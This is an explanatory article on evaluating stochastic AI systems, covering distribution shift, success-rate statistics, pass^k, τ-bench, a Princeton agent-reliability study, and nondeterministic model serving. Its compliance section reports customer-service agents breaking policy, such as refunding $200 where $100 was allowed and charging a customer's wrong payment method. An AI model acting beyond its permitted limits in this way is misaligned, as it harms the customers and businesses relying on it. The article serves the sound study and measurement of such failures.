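# Testing and evaluating stochastic AI systems under distribution shift

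## What a test of a stochastic system can and cannot show

A stochastic AI system can give different outputs for the same input. Large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, are the most familiar example. They produce text one fragment at a time, and the software usually picks each fragment at random, using probabilities that the model has computed. Before releasing a product built on such a model, companies test it on a sample of requests. After release, people send requests that differ from the sample, and the difference may grow as users and circumstances change. Distribution shift is any difference between the mix of inputs and conditions in the test (the test distribution) and the mix in use (the deployment distribution).

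Developers who test stochastic AI systems borrow methods from software and reliability engineering. Many of these methods were designed for machines that behave the same way each time they receive the same input.

### The ordinary software test

A conventional software test has a fixed input, an expected output and one verdict. Suppose a function adds 20% sales tax. The test gives it a price of 50 and checks that it returns 60. If it does, the test passes and will keep passing unless someone changes the code, so one run is enough. That run also gives some evidence about how the function handles prices of 51 and 52, because the same lines of code process them.

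Conventional software testing works because the output is repeatable, there is one right answer, the system stays the same between the test and its use, and the programmer knows what kind of input will arrive. An AI system can violate all four assumptions.

Repeatability is usually the first thing lost in testing a stochastic system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) discusses AI agents, in which a language model calls software tools over many steps. A test of an agent may pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the agent. Ordinary software has such "flaky" tests too, but programmers treat them as a nuisance and try to remove them. In an agent, the variation comes from the way the model generates text. *Introducing AI Evals*, a guide for web developers from Chrome for Developers, gives the example of an application that takes a company's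 name and description and returns a motto and a colour palette. The same company can get a different motto each time. If a tester reports a toxic output that nobody can reproduce, the team does not know whether to block the launch.

The motto generator has no single right answer either, and Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that even human labellers may disagree about which outputs are correct. A test that accepts only one exact string would reject most of the good mottos.

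A product's developer often rents the model from another company, which may update it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, includes the model's weights, standing instructions, document retrieval, filters and request routing in the tested configuration. A change to any of them can make earlier test results less relevant.

Inputs are the hardest to specify because people can phrase the same request in countless ways. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. A pass on one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will pass on another. However, the model is old, the result is extreme, and the experiment did not measure how often real users write prompts in the formats that lower accuracy.

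A task is an input together with a way to judge the result. A run is one execution of the system on one task, and the task's success rate is the probability that a single run is acceptable. The grader is the program, person or model that judges the run (software engineers call it an oracle). An evaluation is a set of tasks with graders and a rule for turning the results into a score. If a system has a 90% success rate on each of 50 tasks and the runs are independent, it will pass all 50 only about 0.5% of the time when each task is run once. A developer who requires every task to pass, as with ordinary tests, would reject this system almost every time, and would wrongly think it perfect on the rare occasions when it passed them all.

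### Three engineering practices

In test-first development, a programmer writes a test before the code it checks, watches the test fail, and then writes code until it passes. The test acts as a small specification because the programmer has to decide what counts as correct before seeing what the program does.

Regression testing means rerunning existing tests after a change to check whether it broke something that used to work. For a stochastic system, a regression is a drop in a success rate, so comparing two versions is a statistical problem. Some tools write regression tests automatically by recording what the program does now. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that such tests assume the current code is correct.

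Reliability engineering estimates how often a system will fail in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the American standard definition of software reliability, which is the probability of operation without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adds that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, evidence, and an operating envelope, meaning the users, inputs, tools and conditions that the claim covers.

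Finding faults and estimating reliability require different tests. Testers looking for faults deliberately pick hard and suspicious cases, while testers estimating reliability need cases in the proportions that users will supply. Zhao illustrates the difference with Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, where about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Repairing many bugs can therefore make very little difference to users, and a difficult benchmark (a public set of test tasks) can make a system look worse than it is in ordinary use.

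### The failure rate in use

The estimator's target has a simple formula:

failure rate in use = Σ q(x) · f(x), summed over all inputs x

Here q(x) is input x's share of all inputs in use, and f(x) is the probability that a run on x fails. Reliability engineers call q the operational profile, an idea that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) credits to Musa (1993). Zhao writes the formula for a deterministic program, where each input either fails or does not, so f is 0 or 1. For a stochastic system, f can also take any value in between. Testers cannot list every possible input, so in practice they sort inputs into groups. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for systems built from several language models, estimating a failure probability for each group and weighting it by the group's share of use.

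A test replaces q in the formula with its own weights, often by counting every task equally, and estimates f from a few runs.

Consider a system that fails on 2% of routine inputs and 20% of unusual ones. The developer builds a test with 90% routine and 10% unusual inputs:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

In use, 60% of inputs turn out to be routine and 40% unusual:

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%

Users see a failure rate of 9.2%, more than twice the 3.8% measured in the test. The system has not changed, and the test's grading and arithmetic were correct, but users give the system a different mix of inputs. More runs of the same test will make the 3.8% estimate more precise but will not move it towards 9.2%.

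Real scores can be just as sensitive to the mix of questions. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension set and 55.2% on another in the study by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. Under the mixes in the example above, those scores would average 87.3% at 90/10 and 76.6% at 60/40. The study's own mixes were also illustrative. As is usual, nobody had measured how often users ask each kind of question.

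### How precise is a success rate?

A test uses a limited number of tasks and runs, so its result depends partly on chance. A confidence interval indicates how much. If the test were repeated many times and a 95% interval computed each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

Suppose a system succeeds on 80 of 100 independent tasks, with one run each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula. The standard error, a measure of the typical sampling error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of tasks:

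√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

The 95% interval is 80% plus or minus 1.96 × 4 points, or roughly 72% to 88%. Testing 400 tasks instead of 100 would halve the interval's width.

The usual formula somewhat overstates the precision of small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known success rates and found that, with 100 tasks, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a system gets every task right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, so bounding the failure rate takes a different calculation. Bowyer et al. recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is more reliable in small samples. For 80 successes in 100 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval is about 71% to 87%.

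A worse error is to count related results as independent. Some reading tests ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss several of them. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that the standard error for Anthropic's models was 1.34 points when he accounted for this grouping and 0.44 when he did not. Repeated runs on one task are related in the same way, so ten runs on each of 100 tasks are not 1,000 independent observations. Miller calculates that if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using two runs per task instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The rest of the variance comes from the choice of tasks, and only more tasks reduce it. Repeated runs can also measure how consistently a system handles one task.

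The meaning of an interval also depends on which accuracy it estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because it includes the chance variation in which questions the benchmark's makers chose. Neither is accuracy on what users will ask, unless someone has shown that users ask similar questions in similar proportions.

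In the earlier example, 1,000 independent tasks drawn from the 90/10 mix with an observed failure rate of 3.8% give an interval from about 2.6% to 5.0%. With 100,000 tasks, the interval narrows to between 3.7% and 3.9%. Neither interval contains the 9.2% failure rate that users experience, because their tasks come from a different mix. The larger test only gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate on the 90/10 mix.

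The developer can partly correct for this if it recorded the two groups' failure rates separately. Reweighting those rates to the new mix gives an estimate of 9.2% without any new runs. Zhao describes planning a test with reweighting in mind, where the developer tests failure-prone inputs more often than they occur, then weights the results to match the proportions in real use. The estimate is less precise if the original test included few of the inputs that have become more common. Only 100 of the 1,000 tasks were unusual, so the reweighted estimate has an interval of about 6% to 12%. The developer must also know the new mix, and the failure rates within the two groups must still be 2% and 20%. Often they are not, for example when the unusual requests in use are harder than those in the test.

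### Three kinds of distribution shift

Whether reweighting can work depends on what has changed. The standard classification has three kinds of shift. It originated in work on programs that assign labels to inputs, but surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also apply it to large general-purpose models.

**A shift in the inputs**, or covariate shift, changes which inputs arrive but not the right answer for each input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. In the formula, q changes. The move from 90/10 to 60/40 is a mild case because the test included both groups and only their proportions changed. Night images are a harder case if the test contained none,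 because then there is no measured f to reweight.

**A shift in the frequency of outcomes**, or label shift, changes how common each right answer is, while each outcome still produces the same kinds of input. Medical diagnosis is a natural example because the disease determines the symptoms, as *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) observes. Influenza causes the same coughs and fevers in July as in January, but in January far more of the people who cough have it. A program tested in summer may diagnose an ambiguous cough as a cold and usually be right. In winter it receives more patients with coughs and the same diagnosis is wrong more often, so both q and f can change.

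**A shift in the relation between input and right answer**, or concept shift, makes an old answer wrong for an unchanged input. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives as examples the names of soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States, and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which change over time. Here f can rise while q stays the same. Rerunning the old test will not reveal the problem, because its expected answers are out of date too.

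In practice, changes in use often combine these kinds of shift. When a shop starts selling abroad, it gets requests in new languages, the share of refund claims changes, and a new refund law applies, all at once.

### The grader

The calculations so far assume that every verdict is correct, but graders make mistakes. If the true failure rate is again 3.8%, and the grader misses a quarter of the failures and wrongly rejects 2% of the acceptable outputs, the measured rate will be about 4.8%, and about 40% of the reported failures will be false alarms. Halving the true failure rate would then lower the measured rate only to 3.4%. When failures are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can hide much of an improvement.

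Using a second language model as the grader is cheap but introduces biases. Zhao lists tendencies to favour answers in certain positions, longer answers, and the grader's own outputs. Human raters disagree with one another, and users report only some of the failures they meet. Two graders can agree because they share a bias, so Zhao proposes having experts check a sample of the verdicts and widening the final interval to account for the grader's estimated error.

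Some disagreements are about what counts as failure. When a support assistant declines to answer and refers the customer to a person, one team may record a failure and another a success. Pan and colleagues would count the referral as reliable behaviour if the system had detected that its reasoning was incomplete. They also point out that an agent can reach a correct answer through unsafe tool calls, which a grader will miss if it checks only the answer.

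A grader's accuracy can also change with the system it judges. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of three older model families. In that study, models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Human participants overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. If a new version's errors are more convincing than the old version's, the measured failure rate can fall while the true rate stays the same.

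## Customer-service agents that repeat the same task

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"), a benchmark for customer-service agents. It avoids many of the problems of grading free text by checking only what the agent has done to the company's records, not how it words its replies.

In each task, a language model plays the customer, following private instructions about the customer's identity and request. A database holds bookings or orders, and a written policy states what the agent may do, such as when it may give a refund. The agent talks to the customer and uses software tools to look up and change records. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the final state specified by the task's author, and the run succeeds only if they match. For example, if the customer wanted an earlier flight, the database must show the right passenger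 on the right flight. An agent that skipped a required identity check but made the correct change would still pass.

In the first results, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on online shop tasks and about 35% of runs on airline tasks. Yao and colleagues also estimated that, if it attempted the same shop task eight times, it would succeed all eight times in about 25% of cases.

### Pass@k and pass^k

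That last figure is a pass^8. For a task with success rate p and independent runs, there are two ways to summarise k runs:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one run succeeds

pass^k = p^k, the probability that every run succeeds

Nobody knows exactly how likely an agent is to succeed on a task in a single run (p), so testers estimate pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed, from repeated runs. They run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 64%, which overstates pass^2 on average. A benchmark's score is the average of the estimates for its tasks.

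Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k:

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate by task | 80% on every task | 100% on four tasks in five, 0% on the fifth |
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | more than 99.99% | 80% |
| pass^8 | about 17% | 80% |

Pass@k is useful when someone can easily check several results and keep a good one, as a programmer can with code that has tests. An airline cannot rebook a passenger eight times and keep the best booking. For an airline, pass^8 is the probability that eight customers with the same request all get the right result.

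A customer with a randomly chosen request has a 20% chance of failure with either agent. The predictable agent is easier to manage, because if the airline can recognise the requests that always fail, it can send them to its staff. The erratic agent could fail on any request.

Real agents fall between these extremes. If GPT-4o had succeeded 61% of the time on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Its measured pass^8 was 25%, so it handled some tasks quite reliably and others badly.

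### Variance between tasks and between runs

The same distinction determines how a tester should spend a budget of runs. With T tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

B/T + W/(T·K)

B is the variance in success rates between tasks. W is the variance between runs, which is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, where p is a task's success rate. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding runs per task reduces only the second, which is why there is the limit that Miller calculated.

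For the erratic agent, B is 0 and W is 0.16. One run on each of 50 tasks gives a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, and eight runs on each reduce it to 2.0. For the predictable agent, B is 0.16 and W is 0, so the standard error stays at 5.7 points however often the tester repeats the 50 tasks.

A tester can calculate B (the variance between tasks) and W (the average variance between runs of the same task) from published pass^k scores, because pass^2 is the average of p², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. On the *τ-bench* leaderboard, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a pass^1 of 46.0% and a pass^2 of 32.6% on the airline tasks, so B is 0.326 − 0.46², or about 0.11, and W is 0.46 − 0.326, or about 0.13. A test of 200 runs would then have a standard error of 5.4 percentage points with four runs on each of 50 tasks, or 3.5 points with one run on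 each of 200 tasks.

Repeating tasks reduces the variance even less on some other tests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that the between-task share of the variance, B/(B + W), ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across several models on a coding benchmark. At 0.95, even an unlimited number of repeats would remove only 5% of the variance in the average.

Repeated runs are still the only way to find out which tasks are unstable, and the average score can stay steady even when individual results vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent built on GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, five times. The agent's overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. Yet of 32 test points, 15 passed formal verification every time, one failed every time, and 16 gave mixed results, for a pass^5 of 47% and a pass@5 of 97%.

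W also reflects variation from sources other than the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, timeouts, retries and ambiguous task descriptions among the causes of variation between runs. In τ-bench, the simulated customer is another cause, because it is a language model and can phrase the same request differently each time. An agent may therefore look inconsistent partly because the customer's wording changes between runs.

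*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that comparing agents by pooling raw scores from tasks of different difficulty can make differences between tasks look like differences between agent configurations.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton built a much broader test around repeated runs in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They took four properties from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measured these properties in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

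They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code. Each agent attempted each task five times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its text, to zero where they could. Some variation remains at zero because of how servers carry out the computation. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not offer this setting, so they ran on their providers' defaults.

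The group then reran the tasks under altered conditions:

- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each request, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of hurried users.
- A program injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%. Timeouts, server errors and rate limits were the most common.
- Tools returned the same information in a new format. A field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

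After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. GPT-4o searched the transcripts for rule violations, such as a wrong refund or a missing identity check.

**Outcome consistency** is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. The predictable agent in the table would score 1. The erratic agent would score 0.36 with very many runs, but about 0.49 on average with five, because five runs sometimes agree by luck. With only five runs, the measure somewhat overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents.

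The paper describes its measures as independent of accuracy (the average success rate), but outcome consistency is only partly independent of it. An agent that fails every time scores 1, while an agent with 90% accuracy cannot score below 0.64.

**Robustness** is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.9.

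**Calibration** compares stated confidence with results. The group sorts the tasks into bins by confidence and calculates

1 − Σ (n_b/N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|, summed over all bins b

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, N is the total number of tasks, ȳ_b is the share of tasks in the bin that succeeded and c̄_b is the average confidence in the bin. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on 60 tasks and succeeds on 70% of them. On another 40 tasks it is 60% confident and succeeds on 50%. Its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.84.

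An agent can be well calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it fails from the ones it completes. If it succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, it gets a perfect calibration score of 1. The study therefore also measures discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

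### What improved in 24 months

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The paper suggests that consistent behaviour is easier with τ-bench's fixed set of tools than on the open web, though it does not rule out other causes.

Calibration clearly improved, most of all in the Claude models, but some of the gain on τ-bench may be a by-product of higher accuracy. An agent that always claims complete confidence has a calibration score equal to its accuracy. As of March 2026, the *Benchmark* page of Princeton's online dashboard listed 13 agents for the 26 airline tasks. Several had calibration scores close to their accuracy, including one with 50.0% accuracy and a score of 0.52 and another with 80.8% and 0.82. The top agent had 83.1% accuracy and a calibration score of 0.93, which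 is higher than its accuracy alone would explain.

Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying runs that would fail. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify them. An airline therefore could not rely on most of these agents to flag difficult requests for its staff.

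Compliance, the share of tasks on which an agent broke none of the listed rules, also improved. On the Princeton dashboard, it ranged from 67% to 99%. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples from an automated search of earlier τ-bench transcripts. An agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. Another, using Claude Opus 4.1, charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget.

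Rabanser and colleagues rate most violations as low or moderate in severity, but the dashboard's harm scores imply an average severity weight between 0.5 and 0.75 for tasks with a violation, where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Both assessments use ratings by a language model.

Consistency hardly improved. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and often with a different result. The dashboard's outcome column appears to use an older measure, the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded or all five failed. The top agent succeeded in 108 of its 130 runs, and its five runs agreed on 20 of the 26 tasks. It therefore succeeded in all five runs on between 17 and 20 tasks, so its pass^5 is between 65% and 77%, compared with an average success rate of 83%.

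Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The authors suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a problem. Smaller models may also be consistent because they repeatedly fail the same tasks. An agent with 32.1% accuracy had matching verdicts on 69% of the tasks, compared with 31% for an agent with 65.4% accuracy. Temperature settings may also contribute, because many of the larger models were reasoning models that ran on default settings, while most of the small ones ran at zero. This difference in settings also complicates the trend over time, since reasoning models are more common among the newer releases.

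Robustness scores were close to 1 for faults and changed formats, but the fault test was probably milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing program retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. A fault reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. If the experiments ran the code as printed, many tasks contained no fault that the agent could notice.

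Paraphrased requests caused more trouble. Most recent models handled them well on τ-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. The paper's explanation is that a misread airline request still leads to one of a few possible tool calls, whereas a misread research question can lead an agent to run an entirely different search. Robustness to rewording on one kind of task is therefore poor evidence of robustness on another.

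### The faulty airline tasks

The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had found errors in the other 24. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others required flight cancellations that the written policy forbade, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks asked for actions on dates that had already passed.

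Dropping these tasks raised measured accuracy for every kind of agent. Princeton's *Benchmark*, the dashboard's page for all 50 tasks, listed a best accuracy of 58.8% in August 2026, far below the 83.1% on the clean set. The same errors affected the 2024 scores, so those scores understate what the early agents could do on the airline tasks.

The answer-key errors also distorted calibration. An agent that handled all 50 tasks correctly and reported 95% confidence each time would have a calibration score of 0.95. If the grader wrongly failed it on 24 of them, its measured accuracy would be 52% and its calibration score would fall to 0.57, making it look badly overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the two sets, predictability and safety were better on the clean set for almost all agents.

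Consistency did not change in any regular way, which may be because of how it is calculated. An agent that acts correctly in all five runs, but is marked as failing each time because the answer key is wrong, counts as perfectly consistent. Repeated runs cannot expose an error that the grader makes every time. Tasks with wrong answer keys also add to the variance between tasks, so they may account for part of the 0.11 calculated above for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

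Removing almost half the tasks makes the accuracy estimates less precise. For an agent with 80% accuracy, five runs on each of the 26 remaining tasks give a standard error between 3.5 percentage points, if all 130 runs were independent, and 7.8 points, if the runs on each task always agreed. Small gaps between neighbouring agents on the dashboard are therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another. The benchmark's maintainers repaired tasks instead of removing them. Their current version, *τ³-bench*, includes more than 75 corrections based on the work of Cuadron and colleagues.

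### Objections to the study

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a small sample of what agents do, and that they tested only one scaffold on each. A scaffold is the software that presents tools to the model and runs the loop of actions, and a different one could change the results. They plan to add widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

None of the scores estimates how often an agent will fail in use. Such an estimate would require a known mix of inputs, and the paper argues that agents do not yet have one, because users can ask for anything and the tools keep changing. The paper presents its measures as a practical starting point, and an airline could still use them to compare agents.

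The overall reliability score could be criticized as arbitrary. It is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. On the dashboard, the agent that completed 32.1% of the tasks scores 0.69 overall and the one that completed 65.4% scores 0.73, though most airlines would see a large difference between them. The authors reply that users should choose their own weights and look at the separate measures. They leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1% would still get a high score.

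The choice of properties is debatable too. For example, a brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is consistent but useless. The paper's answer is again to let users drop any property that does not suit their purpose. Pan and colleagues keep the four properties but add recoverability and governability for agents that act on outside systems or retain memory.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability would make separate reliability measures unnecessary only at perfect accuracy, where there are no failures left to vary. Below that level, two agents with equal accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail.

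A newer result gives the objection some support. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. It fully completed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times out of five, and six tasks never. Its average was 87.2%, its pass@5 was 88.0%, and its pass^5 works out to 84%. By the Princeton formula, its outcome consistency would be about 0.97. Astra was almost perfectly consistent even though its accuracy was well short of perfect, at least on these tasks, which involve no conversation with a customer. However, repeated runs were needed to show that nearly all the failures came from the same six tasks, because the average alone doesn't show how failures are distributed.

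## Identical requests with different answers: randomness and faults in model serving

The variation that remained at temperature zero in the Princeton study comes partly from the serving software, which combines requests from many users and spreads them over many machines. Faults in this software can also make answers worse without any change to the model.

### How a model picks a token

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software then converts the scores into probabilities:

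p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all tokens j

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new scores. A 500-token answer therefore takes 500 draws, each of which depends on the ones before it. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random.

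Computers calculate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. On most servers, identical requests can still get different answers with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero, even though either setting should make the answer repeatable.

### Why temperature zero still gives varying answers

Computers store most numbers in a model to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three digits has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

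*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme case. He shuffled eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them up, and repeated this 10,000 times, getting 102 different totals.

The operations that a language model uses to generate text normally add numbers in a fixed order for a given set of requests. This contradicts a common explanation for varying answers, which is that a graphics chip (GPU) adds numbers in whatever order its many processors finish. In one test of that explanation, multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave results that were identical to the last bit.

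The order of addition changes when the set of requests changes. A server processes many requests together in a batch because this is much faster than processing them one at a time. Each processor can do a whole sum for one request when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some processors idle, so the software may split each sum between several processors and add the subtotals. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. Other users' requests can therefore change the rounding in a user's result, although no information passes between the requests.

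Tiny differences in token scores change which token is chosen only when the top two are almost tied, but one changed token usually changes the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and then repeated them on a server receiving six requests a second. The first few hundred tokens of an answer were typically the same in both runs, but after the first differing token, almost none of the text matched.

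### Batch-invariant computation and its cost

Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. He got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city, so a count of distinct answers is a poor measure of how often quality varies.

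He then replaced the operations that add up long lists of numbers with batch-invariant versions, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For example, the ordinary software might split a list of 1,000 numbers into four parts of 250, or into more or fewer parts, depending on how many processors are free. The new version always uses parts of 256 and puts the remaining 232 numbers in the last part. After he made this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

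Making the software batch-invariant slowed the server. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the ordinary software.

In a larger experiment, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, always at temperature zero. The wording of the solution changed with the load on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, and the final answer changed on 33 and 16 respectively. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% for Qwen and between 94.6% and 94.9% for Llama. A developer who compares two versions problem by problem could therefore see a few dozen changed answers on a test of this size even if the versions are the same.

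### Adoption by serving software

The two most widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, both added a deterministic mode within months. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The mode remains off by default in SGLang, according to its documentation page *Deterministic Inference*. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as a beta that users have to switch on. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant operations throughout the model's software, with minimal loss of speed, and gives debugging and consistent training as their main uses.

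Much of the demand for reproducible outputs comes from training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another calculates how probable each answer was, so that it can adjust the model. If the two programs round differently, the second adjusts the model using slightly wrong probabilities. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training without a correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through. Training was stable with a standard correction or when the programs matched exactly. Matching them exactly can slow training, and in vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* it made training 2.4 times slower.

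One request that needs a deterministic answer can slow down every request in its batch. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower operations and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. They add that speeding up these operations would take separate work for each model and type of hardware, and suggest this may be why companies largely limit determinism to debugging and verification. Their own system generates text with the faster operations. Only for requests that need determinism, it then recomputes blocks of recent tokens in batches of a fixed shape and discards any text that doesn't match. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed size, which suits a server where every request must be deterministic.

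Making answers repeatable may soon slow serving much less. Xin and colleagues kept most of the fast operations and fixed only the few settings that depend on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. The largest gaps occurred on servers whose queues kept growing. The developers took these measurements themselves, with settings tuned to each kind of traffic. With settings tuned for a different kind, one test took more than four times as long, although the answers would still have been repeatable.

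Existing deterministic modes also do not always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's scores bit by bit while varying the batch size, the way the server divided a long prompt, and the reuse of stored results. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores from vLLM's deterministic mode matched in every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, vLLM and SGLang both had mismatches in every category. vLLM's list of validated models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so a team should test determinism on the exact model and configuration it uses.

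### What a repeatable answer is worth

With a deterministic server, an engineer can reproduce a user-reported failure and check whether a fix works. This works even at temperatures above zero if the server stores the seed of each request. The replay also needs the same model, software version and hardware, because determinism is guaranteed only within one configuration. For an agent, the engineer must also restore the database and the replies from outside tools.

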